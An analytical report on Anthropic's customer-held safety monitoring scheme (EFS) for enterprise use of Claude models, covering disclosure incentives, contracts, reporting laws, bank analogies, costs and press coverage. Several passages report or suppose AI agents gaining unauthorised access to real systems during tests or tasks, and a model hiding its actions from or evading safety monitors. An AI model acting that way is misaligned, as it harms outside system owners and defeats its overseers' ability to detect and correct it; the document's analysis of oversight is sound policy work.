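A company that discovers an insider's attack has legal and practical reasons to deal with it. US courts can hold a company criminally responsible for a crime an employee committed as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors tend to be more lenient with companies that come forward, and destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a separate crime. An employee who attacks outsiders may steal from the company next.

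These are good reasons to stop the employee, but weaker reasons to tell anyone. If the company does tell someone, the victim could sue, or Anthropic could suspend an account that thousands of people use for their work. Companies also often have lawyers run internal investigations so that the findings stay confidential, and sending those findings to Anthropic could forfeit that protection.

EFS could affect whether a company discloses an attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose disclosing an attack would cost a company $2 million in legal fees and compensation, while hiding it would cost $20 million if it came out later and nothing if it didn't. Hiding the attack is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

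Suppose the victim has a 5% chance of tracing the attack by itself. Hiding the attack then costs the company an average of $1 million, half as much as disclosing it. If Anthropic's reviewers could also read the flagged conversations and this raised the chance of exposure to 30%, the average cost of hiding it would rise to $6 million. EFS makes the company better at finding out what happened, but it also removes those reviewers, which weakens one reason to be honest.

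Few executives would calculate this so coldly, and many would disclose the attack because they thought it was right. But Anthropic can influence the decision. If it suspended every company that reported an insider, it would give customers a reason to call real misuse a false alarm. It would do better to be lenient with companies that report misuse promptly and truthfully, and to suspend only those that hide it or repeatedly fail to stop it.

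### Anthropic's remaining powers

Anthropic can do several things without reading stored conversations. Its classifiers can block a request before the user receives an answer, although it lifts some of these blocks for Mythos. On the Claude Platform, it can presumably count the Safety Cases that its software creates for each customer. It also controls access to the model, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a summary of the rules that bind all Claude users, lists throttling, suspension and permanent termination as the consequences of a violation.

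Anthropic's power to demand an answer comes from its general commercial terms. An older version requires the customer to cooperate with "reasonable requests for information" that support compliance with the usage policy, and a later version for customers who buy through a reseller keeps that duty. So even if the EFS terms made reporting back voluntary, Anthropic could probably ask about a particular Safety Case and treat silence as a breach of contract, provided the customer's own agreement contains the same clause.

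The clause doesn't mention Safety Cases, set a deadline or define which records the customer has to hand over, so most disputes would be about what is "reasonable". Asking who used an account and whether the target had agreed to a test seems reasonable under any reading. A demand for full transcripts is harder to defend, because Anthropic offered EFS so that its staff would not need to see them. A law firm could reply that complying would breach its duty to its clients.

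The two versions treat employees differently. The older one requires the customer to use reasonable efforts to make its users comply with the policy, so a bank with good controls might not be in breach when one employee evades them. The reseller version allows the customer "and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the policy. Under that wording, the employee's attack is itself a violation, however careful the bank was. Neither clause requires the customer to warn the victim.

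ConductAtlas states that Anthropic will report violations involving child sexual abuse material to law enforcement, but lists no similar promise for cyberattacks. Anthropic has worked with authorities on serious attacks, but it may have little to give them if the evidence is in a customer's storage.

Anthropic also needs milder penalties than suspension. It could throttle the customer, restrict it to older models, or withdraw EFS and return it to the 30-day default. Under the default, Anthropic's reviewers could read any new content that the software flagged, though not the conversations already in the customer's storage. Withdrawing EFS would be an effective response to a company that Anthropic had stopped trusting. The company might prefer to stop using Covered Models, which would also end the risk.

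On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the safeguards and holds the customer's account, so Anthropic would presumably need Amazon's help to use most of these powers.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can break into a system without anyone at the company intending it. Help Net Security treats this as a different kind of failure from a person abusing the tool, but the security team receives the same type of alert in both cases and has to work out which occurred.

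Anthropic's own experience shows why this is hard. In the three incidents it reported on 30 July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during controlled tests. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic did not regard the incidents as conventional cyberattacks or data breaches. It still concluded that they exposed weaknesses in its operational security and in its models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend).

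Those two conclusions assign responsibility differently. If the problem was operational security, the people who set up and supervised the tests should have prevented the models from reaching real systems. If it was alignment, Anthropic should have trained the models to recognise a real target and stop. Both can be true of the same incident. The systems' owners suffered an intrusion whether or not anyone involved intended to attack a real system.

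A similar dispute could easily arise at a customer. Suppose a bank's engineer tells an agent to find out why payments to a supplier keep failing, and the agent exploits a flaw in the supplier's server to read its error log. The engineer didn't ask for a break-in. The bank had given the agent unrestricted internet access, the supplier had left the flaw unrepaired, and Anthropic had trained a model that would exploit it. US computer crime law generally requires intentional access, which would be difficult to prove against an engineer who didn't know what the agent was doing.

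One proposal for avoiding such disputes is to assign responsibilities in advance. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) describes a framework that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published in May 2026. The framework divides AI systems into five layers, from the business that uses a model to the company that provides it. Exactly one party must be accountable for each activity, and "shared" is not an acceptable final answer.

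Under this rule, the bank could be accountable for limiting what its agent can reach and for investigating the alert, and Anthropic for detecting the break-in and correcting the model's behaviour. EFS fits this scheme fairly well, but someone also has to tell the supplier. The bank is the obvious choice, since it knows what happened and has a relationship with the supplier. But it may decide to say nothing unless a contract or law gives it that task.

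The framework settles who must act but not who is to blame, which depends partly on the conversations. If the engineer wrote "do whatever it takes", the bank looks more responsible than if he told the agent to stay within the bank's systems and it ignored him. A bank has good reason to show Anthropic a transcript that supports a complaint about the model, and reason to withhold one that makes the bank look responsible. Anthropic would therefore receive a biased sample of agent failures, in which its model appears to be at fault more often than it is. An employee who attacked someone deliberately could also blame the agent, and without the transcript Anthropic could not tell whether this was true.

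Anthropic also had a conflict of interest in July, because it was investigating its own models and test procedures. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, imposed new requirements on the outside organisations that run high-risk tests, and planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's September announcement of EFS describes no comparable outside review for a customer that investigates its own agents.

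### Legal duties to report

Laws on AI developers and laws on their customers cover different kinds of incident. The table lists the main reporting rules that could apply.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
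| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it, including Anthropic | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| US banking regulators' incident rule | Banks | A computer incident that materially disrupts the bank, or is likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines that one occurred |
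| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for personal data | A breach of that data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| US securities rules | Most listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it is material |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so whether it covers a particular Claude model depends on how much computation Anthropic used to train it. The law sets a high threshold for harm. Critical safety incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. They also include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its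 developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bank employee who attacked his brother's former employer would fall far below that threshold. The bank's own duties probably wouldn't apply either. The 36-hour rule covers disruption to the bank, and the attack disrupted someone else. Data protection law could apply if he took personal data, but it might be unclear whether the bank or the employee was responsible for that data. The victim may have to report the intrusion to a regulator but would not know who had carried it out.

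Insider attacks on outsiders can therefore fall outside both sets of laws, because they are too small for the laws on AI developers, and the laws on customers mainly cover harm to the customers' own systems and data. Under the 30-day default, Anthropic's reviewers could partly make up for this by warning the victim, as Anthropic did with organisations affected by the espionage campaign. Under EFS, whether the victim is warned depends on the customer.

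### Reporting incidents without reading the evidence

Anthropic would probably learn of an attack that killed dozens of people from the police, the press or the customer, even if it could not read the conversations. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. Signatories to the EU code agree to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report them.

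Explaining the incident would be harder. Under the code, developers must eventually provide a root-cause analysis describing the model outputs that contributed to the harm. Those outputs would be in the customer's storage. The customer might be slow to release them, or have already deleted them if the harm came to light months later. Anthropic could reduce this problem by requiring customers to preserve conversations linked to a suspected serious incident and to provide them for legally required reports.

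Incidents in which nobody gets hurt are the most difficult. Suppose a model working for a customer hides its actions from Anthropic's monitoring, in a way serious enough to meet SB 53's definition. The only evidence might be a few odd sentences in a long transcript. Anthropic's researchers might recognise them, but a bank's analyst, looking for stolen credentials, might close the case. The monitoring software could flag the behaviour, but it is most likely to miss a model that is good at evading monitors. If Anthropic loses access to the conversations, it might not know that there was anything to report.

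Anthropic might comply with SB 53's deadline in this situation, because a developer cannot report an incident it has not discovered. But the law also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* discusses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which serves this purpose. If customers do part of the work of identifying incidents, the framework ought to explain how Anthropic checks that they do it.

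Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, two months before the 30-day rule and five months before Anthropic announced EFS, so it was not written with EFS in mind. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has set out safety goals under the policy and published Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. The policy may still depend indirectly on this kind of monitoring, if Anthropic counts it in a Risk Report among the safeguards that keep risk low.

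Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also predates EFS. It argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely when outsiders use them than when Anthropic does, and that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate such harm from external use. This claim is about misbehaving models rather than misuse by people, and it does not depend on EFS in particular. EFS could still affect it, because customers' staff would now investigate many of the agents that the monitoring flags. A future *Risk Report* could say how much Anthropic thinks those investigations reduce the risk and what evidence it has that customers do them well.

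### The comparison with banks

Banks have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. Their software flags suspicious transactions, and their own staff investigate the alerts. In the United States, if an investigation gives a bank reason to suspect certain crimes, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN. The bank normally has 30 days to file, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

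The banking rules address the conflicts of interest in the three cases above. For many crimes, a bank has to report only if at least $5,000 is involved, but there is no minimum when it suspects one of its own directors, officers or employees. A bank must tell its board about the reports it files, but if the suspect is a director or senior executive, it must not notify that person. Nobody else may tip off the suspect either. The law protects banks from civil liability for reporting, which removes one reason not to report. Banks must also keep the supporting evidence for five years.

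Government examiners can also inspect a bank's files, including cases that its staff decided not to report. EFS customers report to Anthropic, a supplier that wants to keep their business. Anthropic cannot open their files if they have switched off Anthropic Human Review. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggests that customers receive legal protection for an honest report or that they must keep a suspect from seeing the alert.

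Mandatory reporting can lead companies to report too much. Banks risk penalties if they miss a crime but rarely suffer for over-reporting, so they file many weak reports. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. If companies had to report every Safety Case, they could also file many weak reports, since the great majority of cases may be false alarms. A narrower duty could cover only cases in which the company had confirmed that someone used the model to attack an outsider.

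Reporting duties also don't guarantee that a bank will act. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties, after it had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years. Some of its employees had helped the launderers. Even so, prosecutors could eventually reconstruct what happened because the bank had to keep records and give the authorities access to them.

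The large banks that helped design EFS already work under such supervision. The suspicious activity rules may not cover a bank employee who attacks an unrelated company, because they mainly concern crimes against the bank or through it. An examiner could still ask why the bank had closed a Safety Case about its own head of security. A lightly regulated software company has no examiner, so Anthropic could require an outside auditor to reread a random sample of the company's closed cases each year, plus every closed case about anyone who controls the logs. The auditor would follow the customer's confidentiality rules and tell Anthropic only how many cases the company had judged wrongly.

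## Enterprise adoption and how the change was received

Many of the businesses that helped design EFS had found Mythos-class models difficult to use under the June rule, though Anthropic says they generally accepted the security reasons for it. They objected to another company storing their data and to strangers reading it.

### Why the June rule kept firms away

Suppose an asset manager has promised its clients a list of every company that stores their data. Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic discarded the firm's prompts after answering them, so the firm could reasonably leave Anthropic off the list. Once Anthropic began keeping prompts for 30 days, the firm would have to tell every client about the new "trusted data vendor", amend its contracts, and satisfy its own rules on storing and auditing sensitive data. Some clients might refuse. The firm could avoid this by staying with an older Claude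 model.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform had less of this work to do, but a firm that had promised its clients that no supplier would keep their prompts still had to change that promise.

The rule could also affect firms that had never bought Claude. An asset manager that had decided against Fable, for example, might find that its document-search supplier was already sending client files to the model. Forrester warned in June that any software supplier could switch on a Mythos-class model overnight, and advised companies to reassess suppliers that used Fable 5 and to write explicit AI and data terms into their contracts.

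The second objection was about who could read the data, since an Anthropic reviewer would be an outsider. A lawyer who lets an outsider see privileged advice risks losing the privilege, which protects the advice from disclosure in court. A bank working on an unannounced merger keeps a list of the people who know about it, because any of them could trade on the information. Companies train and clear the staff who handle drug-safety reports, which describe patients' reactions to medicines.

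Anthropic said its reviewers could read only flagged content, but that probably reassured these firms less than most. A drug company's questions about toxicity resemble those the biology classifiers are meant to flag, and a bank's questions about flaws in its own payment system resemble an attacker's, so reviewers could be most likely to see the material a firm most wanted to protect.

In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) told professionals in those fields to understand the rule before giving Fable another sensitive document. Some companies that test AI models withheld their proprietary test prompts from Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. A test loses much of its value once a model's developer could have seen the questions.

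Some critics overstated their objections. Willing wrote that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the GDPR covers personal data rather than company secrets in general. It also allows a supplier to store personal data under a suitable contract, for a lawful reason and for no longer than necessary. The 30-day rule made compliance harder for European firms but did not make using Fable illegal.

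Forrester also linked the rule to government access. It noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order that set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. The order concerned models, not customers' prompts, so the matching number is weak evidence of a connection. A simpler concern is that a court or government agency can demand records a company holds, and under Legacy ZDR Anthropic held few.

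### The commercial cost to Anthropic

Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that the rule would upset customers and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Axios quoted the passage in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

The most specific public account of lost business came from Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which stores and manages companies' documents and lets customers use AI models on them. Box requires the models it makes generally available to meet standards on zero data retention, compliance and hosting. Fable did not meet the data retention standard, so Box's customers had to use a separate exception process to get access. Constellation Research's *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options* quotes Levie telling investors that, as a result,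 "there can be less adoption". He guessed that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue".

Levie was well placed to see which models companies chose, but he gave no figures. He also stood to gain from the argument, because on the same call he promoted "model neutral" platforms such as Box, which let customers switch between AI suppliers. But his forecast was accurate. He also expected Anthropic to offer something that "kind of technically resembles ZDR", which describes EFS fairly well.

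Larry Dignan of Constellation Research called the retention policy "a big unforced error", particularly since OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero data retention (ZDR). Whether it was unforced is debatable, because Anthropic had a security reason for the rule, knew that it might lose business, and had no equivalent of EFS ready in June. But it could have allowed selected customers temporary ZDR on Fable while it built one, an option it took in September. Dignan's criticism would be fair if the same offer had been safe enough in June.

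Microsoft was the most prominent company to limit its use of the model. Willing reported that the rule had prompted Microsoft to restrict Fable internally. Microsoft sells access to Claude through Foundry, so it was offering customers a model that it limited for its own staff.

### How Anthropic designed EFS with customers

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important (one whose failure could damage the world's financial system). It named Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa among the others. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours on this work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

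The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC) was one of the groups involved. Its members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Help Net Security reported that eight ARC members spent months working with Anthropic. Scott DePasquale, ARC's president, said they had defined what a systemically important bank would need before it could run the most capable models. Their requirements covered who holds the data and the keys, as well as the limits on automated and human review.

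Consulting these firms was a good way to find out what had stopped them from using the models. They knew which contracts and regulations were the obstacles, and the storage and review options in EFS closely match their complaints.

It was a less reliable way to decide how much oversight Anthropic should give up, because the customers would benefit from more privacy while much of the harm from a missed attack could fall on other organisations. Anthropic's list of participants contains customers and cloud partners, but no one representing the likely victims. Banks are partly an exception. Criminals often attack them, so they have reason to want good monitoring of everyone else's accounts as well as privacy for their own.

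The September announcement includes more than a dozen statements of support. Sharma of Wells Fargo said, "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them." Pogorelec reported that when the beta opened in November, Omar Santos, a distinguished engineer at Cisco, said that keeping customers in control of their data without abandoning safety was "critical to broader adoption of advanced AI in security-sensitive organizations".

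Anthropic chose these endorsements and had little reason to publish a statement from a company that had considered and rejected EFS. Many came from firms that had helped shape EFS or planned to sell products that depend on it. Snowflake, Cognition and Factory, for example, build Claude into services for their own customers. Other statements came from companies that Anthropic labels "service partners", which presumably earn money by helping clients adopt Claude.

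The endorsements show that EFS met the stated requirements of some demanding buyers. One service partner said the safeguards let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously could not. But the September statements came almost three months before the beta opened, so they cannot show how many false alarms customers receive or how well EFS catches attacks.

### What EFS costs

Anthropic charges no fee for EFS. A customer that stores the data in its own cloud account pays the cloud provider for storage, each file read or write, and data transfer out.

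A hypothetical company with 10,000 users who each send 50 requests a day would generate 15 million exchanges a month. If each request and its response together take up 100 kilobytes, that makes 1,500 gigabytes a month. The table assumes that the company deletes data after 30 days and pays prices close to Amazon's usual US rates: 2.3 cents per gigabyte for a month's storage, half a cent per 1,000 writes, 0.04 cents per 1,000 reads and 9 cents per gigabyte of egress.

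| Monthly charge | Software reads each exchange once | Software rereads the last 30 days every day |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $35 | $35 |
| Writes | $75 | $75 |
| Reads | $6 | $180 |
| Egress | $135 | $4,050 |
| Total | About $250 | About $4,340 |

The customer's cost depends mostly on how often the monitoring software rereads old data, which Anthropic controls. A customer on Amazon Bedrock would probably pay less in egress fees, because its data stays within Amazon's cloud.

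Either storage bill would be small compared with the bill for the model. A hundred kilobytes of text is roughly 25,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. Fable 5.1 had a base price of $10 per million input tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. If nearly all the text were input, the company would pay about $3.75 million a month for the model. Discounts for text the model has already processed could reduce this a great deal, but the storage bill would still be minor.

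Staff time is likely to cost more than storage. In the earlier example, a company with 10,000 users needed about one full-time analyst to investigate false alarms. At $150,000 a year, that analyst would cost $12,500 a month, nearly three times the higher storage bill. The company also needs engineers to set up the storage and keys, and lawyers to check the terms.

A large bank may still save money, because it no longer has to add Anthropic as a data vendor and renegotiate thousands of client contracts. A company that had already accepted 30-day retention would save little and take on the new task of investigating misuse.

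### Eligibility and smaller firms

Anthropic decides who gets EFS, and its application page does not give detailed criteria. Anthropic's page on Covered Models describes EFS as meant for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data. If Anthropic applies that description strictly, a company that merely prefers to keep its own records might not qualify.

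A law firm with 20 lawyers has the same duty of confidentiality as one with 2,000. But the smaller firm may have no cloud storage account, nobody to investigate alerts, and no contact at Anthropic to help with its application. It probably also uses Claude through the ordinary chat product rather than the API. Anthropic said in September that EFS would support Claude Enterprise, its chat product for large organisations, but Pogorelec's list of the services available in November does not include it.

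The law firm could instead buy a legal research tool whose developer uses EFS. The developer would store the prompts and investigate the alerts, so the firm would need to trust the developer with its clients' secrets, as it may already do. Anthropic said in September that it was working to support such products for customers who are themselves eligible for EFS. If the end customer has to qualify, buying through a developer would not help a firm that Anthropic had turned down.

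Temporary ZDR on Fable has similar limits. Certain products built on Claude may extend it to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse, so a firm that relies on it could lose access at short notice.

Smaller firms may therefore have to choose between the 30-day default and an older model. Many will find the default acceptable, since they never had ZDR. The choice is harder for small firms with strict duties, such as medical practices or boutique investment banks, because they have the same reasons as large companies to want EFS but lack the resources to run it.

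### OpenAI's and Microsoft's arrangements

OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. It was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. OpenAI contrasted its approach with recent deployments that required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content, an obvious reference to Anthropic's rule.

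OpenAI gave much the same reasons as Anthropic for monitoring across requests. It wanted to detect behaviour such as agents continuing to work after someone has told them to stop.

The table compares Private Safety Processing, as OpenAI described it in August, with EFS for a Claude Platform customer that uses its own storage and automated review.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
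|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | The customer's cloud storage | Infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI was also developing storage of its own with customer-controlled keys |
| What software analyses | A rolling window of prompts and responses | Prompts and responses across related interactions |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | The full alert |
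| What the provider's staff learn | Presumably that a Safety Case exists, plus what the customer reports | The alert's category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer, which reports back | The customer, which can choose to share information |
| Who decides on enforcement | The customer acts first, and Anthropic can restrict access | OpenAI, using the alert's category and severity; the customer can appeal |

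The main difference is what happens after an alert. OpenAI said it could use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against an account, and the customer could then supply evidence if it disagreed. This gives the customer a reason to respond, since it could lose access if it doesn't. But OpenAI might also restrict an innocent customer over a false alarm that its own staff cannot check. Anthropic's approach gives the customer more time to find an innocent explanation, but relies more on the customer to investigate and report honestly.

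OpenAI was clearer than Anthropic about what its staff would see. It said they would not have the customer's keys, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the automated systems still need to read the content, as they do under EFS.

OpenAI's preview may have influenced when Anthropic announced EFS. Anthropic promised the system before it was ready, which would make sense if the company feared losing customers. The preview probably did not prompt the design, since the eight ARC members alone had spent months working on it.

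Years earlier, Microsoft had let some businesses avoid human review. By default, its Azure OpenAI service could store prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and authorised Microsoft employees could read any that its systems flagged for possible abuse. Approved customers could have both the storage and the review turned off, which suited firms with confidential material. Like EFS, the option required an application and was easier for large customers to get.

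The Azure option shows that a major provider was willing to give up human review for selected customers well before Mythos-class models existed. But Microsoft did not require those customers to keep records or investigate anything in its place. Because the conversations were not stored, nobody at Microsoft could go back and look for an attack spread over several weeks. EFS requires more of the customer and preserves more of the evidence, which seems appropriate for models that can write working exploits.

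### Adoption since the beta opened

Anthropic's documentation on EFS and Pogorelec's report on the launch give no figures for how many customers have joined the beta, how much they use Covered Models or how much revenue they bring in. Any figures published by early December would have covered less than two weeks, and large banks often take months to approve a new system.

Temporary ZDR could slow adoption further. An eligible customer can use Fable 5.2 for internal work without storing prompts or investigating Safety Cases, so it has little reason to switch to EFS until Anthropic ends the offer. Customers that want Mythos have more reason to switch to EFS early, because the offer covers only Fable.

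It will also be hard to tell whether EFS attracts customers, because Anthropic announced it alongside cheaper and better models. Constellation Research reported Anthropic's estimate that typical workloads would cost 25% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. According to Axios, Anthropic also said some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

The most useful figures would be how many EFS customers had previously refused 30-day retention and how many had accepted it, because the effect of EFS on detection depends on that mix. Total revenue from EFS customers would not separate the two groups.

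### How the press described the change

In September, much of the coverage treated EFS as a commercial retreat. Willing wrote that Anthropic was "backing away" from its retention requirement, and PYMNTS emphasised customer complaints. The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) called the change a "U-turn" and linked it to Anthropic's expected IPO. Axios described the September release as a set of new steps Anthropic was taking to keep customers.

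Anthropic said customer complaints led to the change, which is good evidence that they did. The connection to the share sale is more speculative. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, as PYMNTS noted, so it had reason to respond to their complaints whether or not it was about to sell shares.

Some of this coverage overstated the change. Willing's headline said that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement, and The Business Index said it had scrapped the 30-day rule. The rule remained the default, and EFS customers would still have to store their data. The Business Index acknowledged this when it joked that the data had "just moved rooms". The Stack more accurately reported that the monitoring would continue.

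Other outlets presented EFS mainly as a gain for privacy. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* mostly repeated the company's announcement. Help Net Security offered more analysis, covering the work customers would take on and what Anthropic had left unexplained.

Willing also advised buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, and which countries' authorities could access the infrastructure. For instance, a European bank that keeps its data in its own account with an American cloud provider may still have to consider US law.

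In their November headlines, Bonifacic wrote that Anthropic "softens" its retention policy, while Kovacs wrote that it "expands" its safeguards. Both descriptions are accurate, because the change relaxes the rules for companies moving from the 30-day default and tightens them for companies moving from Legacy ZDR.

Pogorelec and Abdullahi focused on how EFS works. A caption on Abdullahi's article said the safeguards catch rogue activity "without reading customer data", but the monitoring software does read the data. A security team that relied on the caption could misdescribe the system to its lawyers.
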